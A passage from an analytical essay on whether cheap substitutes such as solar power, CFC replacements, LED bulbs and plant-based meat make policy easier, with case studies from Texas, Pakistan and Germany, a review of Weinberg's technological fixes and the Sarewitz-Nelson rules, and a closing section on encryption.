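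Members could begin filing bills on 9 November and have until 12 March, according to SPEER's *Policy Edition*, a newsletter on energy efficiency policy. Even before the election, observers expected new restrictions. One reason, according to a fellow at the R Street Institute in Kiowa County Press' *Some Texas GOP lawmakers turning away from wind and solar*, is that some people dislike wind and solar because they have become real competitors to gas. After the 2025 session, the solar industry told ENR, a construction magazine, that the bills would probably return. Solar supporters' own plans for 2027 include fair payment for the power households send to the grid and wider access to small balcony panels, according to Parsons in *TXSES Heads Into 90th Legislature*.

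If new restrictions fail in 2027, that will be weaker evidence that low prices can withstand political opposition than the 2025 result was. A Democratic House and governor might reject the restrictions even if solar power were expensive.

Meanwhile, construction continued. ENR listed a 600-megawatt solar farm in Swisher County among the projects completed or under way in 2025. By August 2026, solar and batteries made up 70% of the 460 gigawatts waiting to connect to ERCOT's grid. Gas made up just under 17%, or about 78 gigawatts, up from less than 10 gigawatts about three years earlier. Vegas credited the state's loan fund for much of that increase.

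### The end of the federal tax credits

The Texas industry kept its right to build in the spring of 2025 but lost much of its federal support that summer. In July, Republicans in Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that repealed much of the Inflation Reduction Act. Wind and solar projects that begin construction after 4 July 2026 can receive the main tax credits only if they are running by the end of 2027. The credit for new electric cars ended on 30 September 2025.

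Democrats had designed the 2022 law to survive a change of government. It gave extra money for factories in places that depended on fossil fuels, so that local politicians would defend the new jobs. Meghan Busse, a strategy professor at Northwestern University, said in Kellogg Insight's *Does Climate Policy Stand a Chance?* (2026) that many people had been "something between hoping and relying on this being true". Heatmap News' *A New Theory About Why Biden’s Big Climate Law Failed* cites a count of more than $819 billion in public and private clean investment in the United States since the law passed. Some Republican senators from states that had benefited resisted the repeal, but too few voted against it to stop it.

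Hartman, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that subsidies for young technologies lasted while those for mature ones did not. On this view, a technology loses political support because it no longer needs it. State renewable quotas drove most of the early construction, he notes, but accounted for only 35% of the renewable capacity added in 2023. Developers evidently had other reasons to build by then, although these included federal tax credits.

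The cuts fit only part of Hartman's explanation, because the law did not consistently treat technologies according to their age. It treated batteries and nuclear power more gently than wind and solar, but neither batteries nor nuclear power is especially young. Grid batteries had already fallen sharply in price, and nuclear plants have sold electricity since the 1950s. Clean hydrogen is a much younger industry, but it will lose its credit for projects that begin construction after 2027. Congress may have favoured batteries and nuclear power because they can supply electricity on demand, or because Republicans associated wind and solar with Democrats.

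The repeal did not immediately stop construction. According to the US Energy Information Administration, developers added about 27 gigawatts of large solar farms and 15 gigawatts of batteries in 2025. Early in 2026, they planned to add about 43 gigawatts of solar, 24 of batteries and 12 of wind that year, compared with about 6 of gas.

However, these figures are weak evidence of how the industry will do without a subsidy. Projects started before 4 July 2026 generally still receive the credit if they are finished within four years, so developers had a strong reason to start early. Most plants that open in 2026 and for some time afterwards will therefore be subsidised. A better test will come around 2030, when developers have run out of projects that they started before the deadline.

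Repeal can also raise a technology's cost by more than the lost subsidy. Busse argues that companies hesitate to make long-term investments when each new administration may reverse the last one's policy, and lenders may ask for a higher return for the same reason. For the average solar farm in IRENA's figures, raising the required return from 6% to 8% a year increases the construction cost from about $37 to $45 per megawatt-hour. Engineers would have to cut the cost of building the farm by about a sixth to offset that increase.

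### Whether voters credited Biden

Supporters of the 2022 law hoped that voters would see new projects, thank the government and protect the policy. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley tested the first two steps in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (2026). They surveyed 5,026 American adults online in three rounds in 2024 and calculated how far each person lived from new wind and solar projects and from operating clean-energy factories. They used distance because people's own reports of what is nearby may depend on their party. They compared people within the same state, adjusting for differences such as the local workforce.

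About 27% of adults said they had seen a new clean energy project in the past year. The fifth of respondents who lived nearest to a factory were 6.3 percentage points more likely to have noticed a project than those who lived farthest away. For wind and solar projects, the difference was 6.6 points. But people who lived closer were no more likely to hold the Biden administration responsible. The results rule out an increase of more than about seven points, but not a smaller one. Nationally, 41% held Biden responsible, and about 49% held their governor responsible.

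The same researchers collected public statements about 327 clean-energy factory projects announced between August 2022 and December 2024, and used a language model to classify whom each statement credited. Governors commented on about two-thirds of the projects and the Biden administration on about half. Republican governors commented on 59% of the projects in their states but never credited Biden. Companies most often thanked governors and local officials, perhaps because the companies would still need these officials' help after the next presidential election.

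Gazmararian told Heatmap News that he had visited Weirton, West Virginia, where a battery factory stood on the site of an old steel mill, and asked a local politician who was responsible for it. The politician laughed and named the governor's dog, which the governor took to public ceremonies. The state had offered its own incentives to the company, so the governor deserved some of the credit.

A study published by the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy at the University of Pennsylvania found that people saw the local benefits of clean-energy factories but did not reliably connect them with federal policy. The projects did more to mobilise opponents than supporters. *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes* (Umit, 2021) followed households in Germany, Britain and Switzerland over time and found that installing solar panels did not noticeably change their political attitudes, even though many were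 paid for their electricity.

These studies weaken the case for one form of policy feedback, in which ordinary beneficiaries come to support the policy. They do not test whether a low price protects a technology from political opposition. Gazmararian and his co-authors measured how near people lived to projects, not how much clean power cost or whether it lowered their bills. People may find it even harder to credit a government for a lower bill than for a factory, because they would have to know what they would have paid otherwise. The surveys also did not cover lobbying by companies, which mattered more in Texas.

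The law might have been repealed even if voters had credited Biden. A summary from Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Inquiry & Impact* describes the repeal as happening outside the realm of public opinion, with only one party's votes. Half of the Republicans surveyed thought that green projects brought economic benefits, yet almost every Republican in Congress voted for the repeal. Gazmararian suggests that sharing credit with governors may even make a climate policy last longer, because a policy that everyone associates with one president becomes a target for the other party.

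### When the government refuses a permit

The Trump administration also restricted wind and solar projects directly. On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump stopped new offshore wind leases and ordered agencies to pause approvals for wind projects on land and at sea. In July the Interior Department required its political leadership to review decisions on wind and solar projects that staff used to handle. Most American wind and solar farms stand on private land, but many need a federal decision about wetlands, wildlife or a road across public land.

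Offshore wind was the most exposed to political opposition, because every project in federal waters needs federal approval. In August 2025 the government halted Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete. A judge let work resume a month later. In December another court struck down the general pause on wind approvals. The government also suspended five offshore projects that month, citing national security. Early in 2026 judges again allowed construction to continue.

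The courts protected projects that already had permits and on which developers had spent billions of dollars. They could do much less for a company that had not yet started and could see how the government had treated its rivals. Offshore wind was also among the more expensive renewable technologies. Hartman puts the cost of state offshore wind requirements in the Northeast at more than $100 for each tonne of emissions prevented. Offshore wind developers therefore faced both high costs and a hostile permit office, whereas developers of the cheapest solar farms in Texas could often avoid dealing with the federal government.

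In late 2026, Congress passed a general overhaul of energy permits that would speed up reviews and limit lawsuits. By 2 December it was on its way to the president (Hammann, 2026, *Texas Democrats split on permitting overhaul headed to Trump*). Environmental groups disagreed over it because it could help renewable projects but also included provisions for oil and gas (Brown and Simon, 2026, *Senate permitting bill speeds up renewables, divides greens over oil and gas*). Hartman would put faster permits among the policies that save money, but a deadline for decisions helps a solar company only if officials use it to approve projects as well as refuse them.

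### Pakistan's solar imports

In Pakistan, people could buy solar panels as a cheap substitute for grid power without waiting for a power company or a large public subsidy. The country imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, roughly twice as much as the year before, according to Ember, an energy think tank. Nearly all of them came from China. The power plants on the national grid then had a combined capacity of about 46 gigawatts.

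Grid power had become expensive and unreliable. The government had signed contracts that required it to pay for power plants whether or not anyone used their electricity, and it raised prices steeply under agreements with the International Monetary Fund. Factories, farms and better-off households bought solar panels to avoid the high bills. For them the clean premium was negative, meaning that solar cost less than grid power, and their purchases did not depend on ministers defending a climate target.

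Solar owners' savings shifted grid costs onto other customers. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $10 billion a year and sells 100 million megawatt-hours, so it must charge $100 per megawatt-hour to cover them. If customers with panels buy 20 million fewer megawatt-hours, the charge rises to $125. Higher prices then give more people a reason to install panels. Customers who cannot afford panels, or who rent a flat and have no roof to put them on, pay more of the cost of plants that the country no longer fully uses.

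In March 2025 a cabinet committee approved cutting the price that new solar customers would receive for surplus power from 27 to 10 rupees per kilowatt-hour. The government said that about 283,000 customers with net metering had shifted 159 billion rupees of costs onto others in 2024. It delayed the change after public objections. In February 2026 the electricity regulator replaced net metering with separate prices for buying and selling, and set the selling price for new customers at about 11 rupees. The prime minister responded by asking officials to protect existing contracts.

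The cuts affected only part of the market. By the end of 2024, net metering covered about 4.1 gigawatts of panels, less than a quarter of what the country imported that year. Most panels served people who used the power themselves, such as farmers running water pumps at noon, so a lower price for power sold to the grid made no difference to them.

The government may also have made batteries more attractive by lowering the price at which households sell power to the grid. Suppose a household pays 40 rupees for a unit of grid power in the evening. If it can sell a unit at midday for 27 rupees, storing that unit instead saves it at most 13 rupees. If the selling price is 10 rupees, the maximum saving rises to 30. A household that stores its power sells less to the grid but also buys less from it, which does not solve the government's problem with fixed costs.

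Pakistan's experience partly supports the substitution claim, because cheap panels changed how the country gets its power before the government had a plan. But a political fight over who should pay for the old system followed once the panels were on the roofs. The government could reduce what solar owners earned, but making them give up their panels would have been much harder.

### The backlash in Germany

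German politicians promoted renewable power much earlier than Pakistani politicians did, when it was still expensive. Freed (2026) argues in *Greenlash* that this approach has helped extremist parties. His employer, the centre-left American think tank Third Way, interviewed almost 20 officials, industry figures and climate advocates in Germany. He says the surcharge on electricity bills favoured richer people who owned solar panels, while poorer customers paid a larger share of their incomes.

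Freed also blames the end of nuclear power, European plans to phase out petrol and diesel cars, and above all a heating law passed in 2023. The law favoured heat pumps over gas boilers for new heating systems, and voters feared upfront costs of thousands of euros. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the left-wing populist party of Sahra Wagenknecht blamed climate policy for the decline of German industry. The AfD doubled its share of the vote between the 2021 and 2025 elections, to almost 21%. The Christian Democrats won in 2025 after saying less about the climate and more about industry, and their coalition with the Social Democrats promised to abolish the heating law.

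The heating law is the best evidence for Freed's account. Because of it, many households had to consider an expensive purchase when energy prices were already high. A heat pump that costs €12,000 more than a boiler and saves €600 a year takes 20 years to pay for itself, even before interest. The law would probably have met less opposition if heat pumps had cost no more than boilers.

The electricity surcharge fits the timing of the AfD's rise less well. The government removed it from bills in July 2022, when the AfD was polling at about 10%. The party's support roughly doubled over the following year, as Germany dealt with the loss of Russian gas, high inflation and an argument over the heating law. Immigration was also one of the party's main themes. Freed acknowledges that the war in Ukraine, Chinese competition and the end of cheap Russian energy all hurt German industry, but interviews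 with political insiders cannot separate their effects from those of climate policy. He also finds that the public still supports climate neutrality by 2045 but dislikes how governments have pursued it.

Third Way wants American Democrats to talk more about costs, so the lesson it draws from Germany suits its existing advice. The interviews are still useful evidence of what German politicians believe, and those beliefs can change policy even if they are partly wrong.

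Germans have kept building solar power despite the backlash. They added about 16 gigawatts in 2025, close to the record set the year before, and Freed reports that renewables have reached 56% of the country's electricity. Some conservative mayors support local projects that bring in money or lower costs for nearby companies. After the war with Iran raised energy prices in 2026, the Christian Democrats began presenting clean energy as protection against dependence on foreign fuel.

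German voters were angriest about a rule affecting products that many of them could not cheaply replace. This is consistent with the substitution claim, which concerns cheap substitutes. But households that like their solar panels may still resent being told to change their boilers, so governments cannot count on cheap panels to make the rest of the transition easy.

### Neighbours

People often support solar power in general but oppose a project near their own homes. Robinson Meyer, the founding executive editor of Heatmap News, said its polling had repeatedly found this. Gazmararian's surveys found no general backlash among people living near projects, but he agreed that support tends to be lower for a project next door.

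A low price does little to persuade these opponents, because other people get most of the savings. Suppose a 100-megawatt solar farm produces 140,000 megawatt-hours a year and saves electricity customers $10 on each. If a million households share the $1.4 million, each saves $1.40 a year and probably never notices. Twenty families who dislike the view have much more reason to attend the planning meeting. The savings would be enough to pay each of those families $70,000 a year to accept the farm, but the developer does not have that money if competition has already passed the savings to customers.

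Landowners who receive rent and counties that receive taxes are often more favourable to renewable projects, as they were in the Texas hearings. Opposition is most likely where many people see a project but few earn anything from it. According to The Hill, campaigners against renewables in Texas have found supporters in the outer suburbs, where developers are building many new projects.

Politicians elsewhere have used such objections to propose statewide rules. In 2026, Republican legislators in Arizona considered a bill that would make it a crime to build a new wind or solar farm within four miles of any home without a special certificate from two regulators. A single isolated house would restrict building on about 50 square miles. A Missouri senator proposed halting all solar projects, including those under construction, until the end of 2027. In Wisconsin, Republican senators wanted to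 require local approval before the state could consider a solar project. Rules like these would restrict cheap projects as much as expensive ones.

Neighbours can also delay a project that the government supports. Massachusetts wanted to import hydropower from Quebec to meet its emissions target, but New Hampshire refused to host the power line. Maine agreed, but three environmental groups sued because the line would cross more than 50 miles of undeveloped forest. They lost, but Maine voters then stopped the work in a referendum, after the developer had spent more than $400 million. At 6% interest, each year of delay on that sum costs another $24 million. The developer won the right to finish the line about eight years after the project began, according to Kellogg Insight.

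## Substitutes and rules in other fields

The substitution claim holds only if the substitute comes before the restriction. If a government restricts a product and companies then invent a replacement, the political fight has already taken place, and the restriction may have caused the invention. The order varies among refrigerants, light bulbs and meat, and also among the examples Weinberg chose in 1966.

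### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by 1998. A common explanation of the treaty's success is that substitutes were already available.

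CFC spray cans were easy to replace because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants cost little and needed no research. Large consumer companies began to drop CFCs in 1975, and the United States banned most CFC sprays from 1978. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on the other uses of CFCs, for which no cheap substitute existed, and industry blocked the limits. This fits well with the claim that cheap alternatives create political options, although public interest had also faded by 1980, and the Reagan administration, which took office the next year, opposed new regulation.

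DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had some candidate substitutes for refrigeration but no product. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company's scientists had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too costly. DuPont stopped funding the work in the early 1980s because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained legal. Even in 1986, the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs.

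That clean premium is enormous per kilogram but small per refrigerator. If a $600 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFC, a substitute at ten times the price adds $9, or 1.5%. Manufacturers worried more that a sudden change would make their existing equipment useless, so they wanted time.

DuPont had a commercial reason to want CFCs restricted. It earned little from its main CFCs, which many companies could make. The substitutes required difficult chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few rivals could compete and profit margins would be higher. But nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. After British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, DuPont also feared strict American regulation that would not bind its foreign competitors. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits. An expensive substitute thus helped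 to produce a treaty, because DuPont needed the treaty to sell it. The substitution claim describes the reverse, in which a cheap product makes a rule easy to adopt or unnecessary.

The substitutes took several more years to develop. About six months after the treaty, DuPont still said alternatives for key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The company had recently tested a promising solvent for cleaning electronics and found that it was highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont introduced its first new refrigerants in 1991 and was making eight blends by the end of 1994, ACHR News reports.

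### Whether the treaty caused the research

In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), Eugenie Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, measured how much of this research the treaty caused. She listed 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and counted the American patents that mentioned each one. For comparison, she used 28 air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone. Before 1987, patents on the two groups followed parallel trends, so if patents on the substitutes then rose much faster, general growth in chemical research could not be the reason.

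From 1988 to 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison would predict, an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Scientific articles mentioning the substitutes rose by even more.

Adding up the increases for the 14 molecules gives 294 extra patents a year, but this overstates the total because 40% of the patents mention more than one molecule. Dugoua also counted each patent only once and compared the total with a mixture of pollutants weighted to match the substitutes' history before the treaty. This method gave an increase of 84 patents a year, or about 135%.

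Dugoua found that monthly patenting of substitutes climbed gradually after the treaty of September 1987. This suggests that companies had not been keeping finished inventions secret, because they would then have rushed to patent them before a competitor did. Of the 566 companies that patented substitutes after the treaty, 87% had never done so before, although the other 13% filed more than half of the patents.

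She also considered pressure from consumers, who had seen pictures of the ozone hole. Six of the molecules had only industrial uses that shoppers never see, such as in large cooling plants, and patents on almost all six also rose sharply.

The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the regulation companies expected anyway. Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont managers who thought in 1986 that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. If the treaty talks had collapsed, the ozone hole might have led Congress to act alone, and some of the same research would have followed. Dugoua's estimate also includes the effects of later amendments and the national laws that implemented the treaty. The estimate is good evidence that binding limits caused the research, but weaker evidence that this treaty did.

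Negotiators failed to agree on a full ban on CFCs in 1987, but they agreed on one in the 1990 and 1992 amendments, when companies had a better idea of what substitutes would cost. In Dugoua's account, a modest binding cut forces companies to innovate, and the innovation makes the next cut affordable. New technology did make more policies feasible, which fits the options claim, but companies would not develop it until governments restricted CFCs.

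### Light bulbs

In 2007 President George W. Bush signed a law requiring ordinary household bulbs to become roughly 25% more efficient. If the Energy Department did not complete a stricter rule in time, bulbs would have to produce at least 45 lumens of light per watt from 2020, compared with about 13 for an old 60-watt bulb.

In 2007, manufacturers could already meet the early requirements with improved halogen bulbs. Compact fluorescent bulbs used about a quarter of the power of a traditional incandescent bulb, but many people disliked their colour and slow start. The light-emitting diode (LED), which most homes use now, was far too expensive. Even in 2012, Philips sold an LED replacement for a 60-watt bulb at about $50.

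Suppose a household uses that bulb three hours a day and pays 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Replacing it with a nine-watt LED saves about 56 kilowatt-hours a year, worth $9.50. The LED takes more than five years to pay for itself at $50, but less than three months at $2. Prices fell to around that lower level within about a decade. So when the 2007 law passed, there was already an adequate substitute, but not yet a good one.

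The law was only partly responsible for the good substitute, the LED bulb. It offered a $10 million prize, won by Philips in 2011, for an efficient replacement for the 60-watt bulb, and it made clear to manufacturers that the old bulb had no long-term future. But other countries were also phasing out old bulbs, and makers of phones and televisions wanted better LEDs for their screens. Nobody has separated these causes for light bulbs the way Dugoua tried to for refrigerants.

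Opponents attacked the law while the alternatives were still unpopular. In July 2011 the House of Representatives voted 233 to 193 to repeal the standard, short of the two-thirds the procedure required. That December, Congress barred the Energy Department from spending money to enforce it. Large manufacturers had already changed their production lines and mostly complied anyway.

The Energy Department made the next attempt in 2019, under President Trump, when it decided that the 45-lumen minimum did not apply. According to Green Building Advisor, the manufacturers' association, NEMA, said this would not slow the spread of efficient lighting and estimated that LEDs already made up roughly 70% of ordinary bulbs. The Department of Energy (2022) reversed the decision under President Biden, and since August 2023 retailers have not been allowed to sell most bulbs below the minimum. The rollback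 delayed the rule by more than three years but did not bring back the old bulbs.

In 2024 the department raised the requirement to more than 120 lumens per watt from July 2028. Major manufacturers largely supported this, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for such standards. A replacement for a 60-watt bulb will have to use no more than 6.5 watts, while many LEDs use 8 to 10. For the household above, the change from nine watts to 6.5 saves about 47 cents a year. LEDs have already produced most of the savings, so ordinary voters have little reason to defend or fight the new rule.

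Both standards were still in force in the summer of 2026, but the Trump administration was trying to make future ones harder to adopt. In July the Energy Department proposed new procedures for setting appliance standards. The department's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright complaining about dryers that need several cycles to dry clothes. The proposal does not repeal any existing bulb standard (inside.lighting, *DOE Seeks New Path for Future Light Bulb Standards*, 2026). Federal law forbids the department to weaken a final standard, so a full repeal would need Congress.

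Under the proposal, a new standard would normally have to cut a product's energy use by 10% over 30 years, or save 2 quadrillion British thermal units. The department calculated that this test would have blocked 30 of its 86 past rules while keeping about 91.5% of the energy savings, according to inside.lighting's *DOE Proposal Could Slow the Pace of Lighting Energy Standards* (2026). The 2024 bulb rule would have passed, because the department expected it to save 17%, or about 4 quadrillion units. A later rule that made LEDs another 3% more efficient probably would not have passed.

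*Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* (Walton, 2026) reports that manufacturers had asked for some of these changes but told the department not to apply them to standards that were already final. A company that has already rebuilt its factory to meet a standard gains little if that standard is repealed. Mike Lee, the Republican chair of the Senate energy committee, introduced a bill in August to make new standards harder to issue. By September the Senate was considering legislation that could also help repeal old ones, according to *A New Bill Could Help Obstruct Future Energy Efficiency Standards* (Dalban, 2026). Most people would keep buying LEDs even if the legislation passed, because LEDs are now cheap enough.

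### Meat

Consumers are more likely to notice a substitute for meat than a substitute refrigerant. Advocates of plant-based meat have often argued that most consumers would switch if it matched animal meat in price, taste and convenience. Jacob Peacock's *Price-, Taste-, and Convenience-Competitive Plant-Based Meat Would Not Currently Replace Meat* (2023) reviews the evidence and concludes that most would not, because habits, identity and other social influences also affect what people choose.

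*Consumer preferences for farm-raised meat, lab-grown meat, and plant-based meat alternatives* (Van Loo, Caputo and Lusk, 2020) reports an experiment in which Americans made imaginary purchases, choosing between beef and three substitutes. At equal prices, 72% of those who chose a product chose beef, 23% chose one of the two plant-based products and 5% chose meat grown from cells. Beef kept a majority even when the substitutes were half the price.

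People may behave differently in a real shop, and the participants may have doubted that the substitutes would taste as good. The result can also be read more hopefully, because a combined share of 28% would be many times these products' current share. Cheap substitutes could therefore replace a lot of meat without replacing most of it. Peacock's title refers only to current consumers, and people who grow up with better substitutes might choose differently.

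Critics of the review replied that hardly anyone believes equal price and taste would be enough. Peacock answered by quoting an advocacy organisation and other researchers who had described the idea in similar terms. When the journal *Appetite* published a revised version in 2026, Peacock changed the title to say that the substitutes would not replace "the majority of meat consumption".

Sales of plant-based meat barely rose between 2021 and 2022, according to Truthdig's *The New Science the Plant-Based Industry Needs to Know*, and the American company Beyond Meat's revenue then fell from $419 million in 2022 to $326 million in 2024. But Beyond Meat's products still cost more than ordinary meat and many people thought they tasted worse, so the decline does not show what would happen if they matched it on both. The supermarket chain Lidl provided a better test of price alone in late 2023,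 when it cut the prices of its own plant-based range in Germany to match the animal products. Lidl reported that sales of the range rose by more than 30%. A 30% rise would take a product with 2% of the market to 2.6%.

Several American states banned cultivated meat, a substitute that companies grow from animal cells, when almost nobody could buy it. Federal regulators first allowed its sale in June 2023, and two restaurants served small amounts of chicken. Florida and Alabama banned it in May 2024. By the end of 2025, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska had also banned it, and Indiana and Texas had each imposed a two-year ban. Many of the politicians behind the bans said they were protecting ranchers.

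Incumbents opposed cultivated meat while it was still far more expensive than conventional meat, a stage at which Breetz and her colleagues expected them to ignore a new technology. Banning it was easy because no state had many customers, workers or suppliers who stood to lose. Solar power in Texas, by contrast, had many of all three by 2025. If cultivated meat becomes cheap, its makers will first have to regain the right to sell it in the states that banned it, and they will have few local allies until they do.

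### What happened to Weinberg's examples

**The intrauterine device in India.** Weinberg thought the intrauterine device would make population control much easier because a woman had to decide only once to use it. India began a national campaign in 1965 and fitted about 900,000 devices in 1966–67, but two years later the annual number had fallen to about half that. Many women had bleeding or pain, clinics offered little follow-up care, and rumours spread. Weinberg had overlooked the decision to keep the device, which a woman in pain faces every day.

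The government turned to sterilisation. During the 1975–77 state of emergency, officials worked to quotas and forced or pressured many people into the operation. Doctors sterilised more than eight million people in one year, and anger about the sterilisations helped defeat Indira Gandhi's government in 1977. Indian women now have about two children each, compared with almost six in the mid-1960s, but only about 2% of married women use an intrauterine device. Female sterilisation is much more common, and women also marry later and stay at school longer.

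**Nuclear desalination.** Sponsors in Southern California planned a large plant of the kind Weinberg wanted, on an artificial island off Orange County. They abandoned it in 1968 after the estimated cost rose from $444 million to $765 million. A Soviet reactor on the Caspian Sea supplied a desalination plant from the 1970s until 1999, but few others followed.

Weinberg was more accurate about desalination than about reactors. Most new desalination plants use grid electricity to push seawater through membranes instead of boiling it. In 2020, an Israeli plant agreed to supply water for about $1.55 per thousand gallons. Los Angeles paid 20 to 25 cents in 1966, or $2 to $2.50 in today's money, so the best plants have reached Weinberg's target for city water. They have not reached the ten cents, or about $1 today, that he expected for farms. The plant at Carlsbad, California, charges more than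 $6. Los Angeles instead uses less water in total than it did around 1970, despite having a million more people, partly because of efficient toilets and partly because of the rules and appeals that Weinberg considered impractical.

Weinberg's prediction about safer cars was his best. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Better roads, better medical care and less drunk driving also helped, but the federal road safety agency estimates that vehicle safety features saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012.

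Seat belts account for more than half of that total, but they work only if people wear them. Carmakers had offered belts before Congress passed a law in 1966 that let the government require them in every car, yet in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore them. States began requiring people to wear belts in 1984, and about nine in ten do now. This second rule, aimed at drivers' habits, was needed before belts saved most of the lives they could.

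**The hydrogen bomb.** No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the great powers have not fought a full-scale war with one another. This gives Weinberg's view some support. He also hoped that Chinese leaders would become less militant once they were familiar with the weapon. China tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, and in 1969 it fought the Soviet Union, which also had the bomb, on their border. Neither side let the fighting grow into a larger war.

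Sixty years without a nuclear war is too short a time to show that the arrangement is safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1966, the world would still have had about a 55% chance of reaching 2026 without one. A fix that fails once in a century would probably look successful for most of that time, and its failure could kill more people than the fixes in all the other examples saved.

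### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

In December 2008 two American scholars of science policy, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, published three rules for judging in advance whether a technological fix will work. They thought that technology can do great things but that people oversell it as a cure for social ills, as ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises. The rules amount to this:

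1. **Cause and effect:** the technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution.
2. **Agreed measure:** people must be able to judge its effects by criteria that few of them dispute.
3. **Existing core:** research helps most when it improves a standard technology that already works.

In *Three rules for technological fixes*, Hill explains that their main comparison was between vaccinating children and teaching them to read. Researchers have studied both at length but have made far more progress with vaccines. A vaccine produces immunity in a badly run clinic as well as in a good one, and doctors can count the cases of disease. The results of a reading method depend on the teacher, the pupil and the school, and experts disagree about what counts as success.

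The answers in the table are judgements, and some of them are debatable.

| Technology | Cause and effect | Agreed measure | Existing core | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New refrigerants | Yes | Yes | Partly: known molecules, little industrial experience | Success, after a rule |
| LED bulbs | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Success |
| Plant-based meat | Only if people eat it instead of meat | No | Yes | Small market |
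| Intrauterine device in India | Only while women keep it | Disputed | Yes | Failure as a national programme |
| Nuclear desalination | Yes | Yes | Yes, for both reactors and stills | Failure |
| Safer cars | Mostly, though belts need wearing | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Hydrogen bomb | No, it depends on what leaders believe | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Solar power | Mostly | Yes for cost, less so for value to the grid | Yes | Success in cost, partial in emissions |

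The first rule explains a lot. A refrigerant without chlorine cannot destroy ozone through chlorine, whoever uses it, but a plant-based burger helps cows only if the buyer eats it instead of beef. Solar power falls between the two. A panel produces clean electricity automatically, but emissions fall only if a power station burns less fuel as a result.

However, the answer depends on the definition of the problem, so someone who already knows the result can choose a definition that makes the rule fit. An intrauterine device passes as a remedy for unwanted pregnancy because it reliably prevents pregnancy in a woman who chooses to use it. It does not pass as a remedy for India's population growth, because its success there also depends on clinics, husbands and how many children people want.

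The rules fail more clearly on nuclear desalination. It passes all three because a still removes salt from water whatever people think, anyone can measure the price, and both reactors and stills existed in 1966. It failed because it cost too much, and the rules do not cover cost. They also do not cover who might object, so no one could have used them to predict the bans on cultivated meat.

The three rules also do not explain timing. The leading CFC substitutes satisfied the rules about as well in 1981, when manufacturers stopped work on the substitutes, as in 1988, when they were racing to patent them. The molecules were the same, but by 1988 companies expected governments to restrict CFCs. Solar cells satisfied the rules just as well in the 1980s, while the American government was cutting their research budget heavily.

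Three Spanish economists, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, suggest using the rules to screen technologies within a longer process of choice and policy-making. Used this way, the rules would have given Weinberg reason for caution about the hydrogen bomb and perhaps the intrauterine device, while the cost of desalination would have been considered at a later stage.

Even as a screen, the rules gave poor guidance on climate change. Sarewitz and Nelson thought that machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air fitted their rules better than an attempt to remake the world's energy system, because such a machine acts directly on the problem and anyone can measure how much it collects. Yet air capture still costs hundreds of dollars a tonne, while the price of solar power has fallen by about 90% since they wrote. An Icelandic plant that was the world's largest when it opened in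 2024 was designed to collect 36,000 tonnes a year, equal to about half a minute of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels.

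## Technologies that remove options or add harmful ones

Strong encryption took a policy option away from governments, unlike safer cars and LED bulbs, which added options. For most of the twentieth century, police with a court order could tell a telephone company to tap a line. In a messaging service with end-to-end encryption, only the users' own devices hold the keys, so the company cannot give police readable messages. The options claim is that technology *mainly* adds policies to the feasible policy set, so it allows for such cases, but it is weaker if they are common. Many people who make the claim also assume that a government with more options will do better, which is sometimes false.

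### Encryption and surveillance

A common cipher uses a key of 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. A billion computers that each tried a trillion keys a second would take about five billion years, on average, to find the right one. A government therefore needs a flaw in the cipher or a way around it to read a message.

A government can often get around encryption. Police can seize an unlocked phone or plant spying software on it, and many companies still record who contacted whom. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone that a dead gunman had used, then dropped the case because an outside party had found a way in. These methods cost money for each phone, so encryption is a bigger obstacle to a state that wants to read everyone's messages than to detectives with one suspect.

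A government can also pressure the seller. Early in 2025, according to press reports, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to its customers' fully encrypted backups, and Apple stopped offering those backups to new British users. Encryption did not stop Britain from choosing this policy, but it made the policy more harmful, because weakening encryption would leave citizens with less protection against criminals and foreign spies. Encryption also gave both ordinary people and drug dealers the option of a private conversation at a distance, as the programmers who called themselves cypherpunks had hoped in the 1990s.

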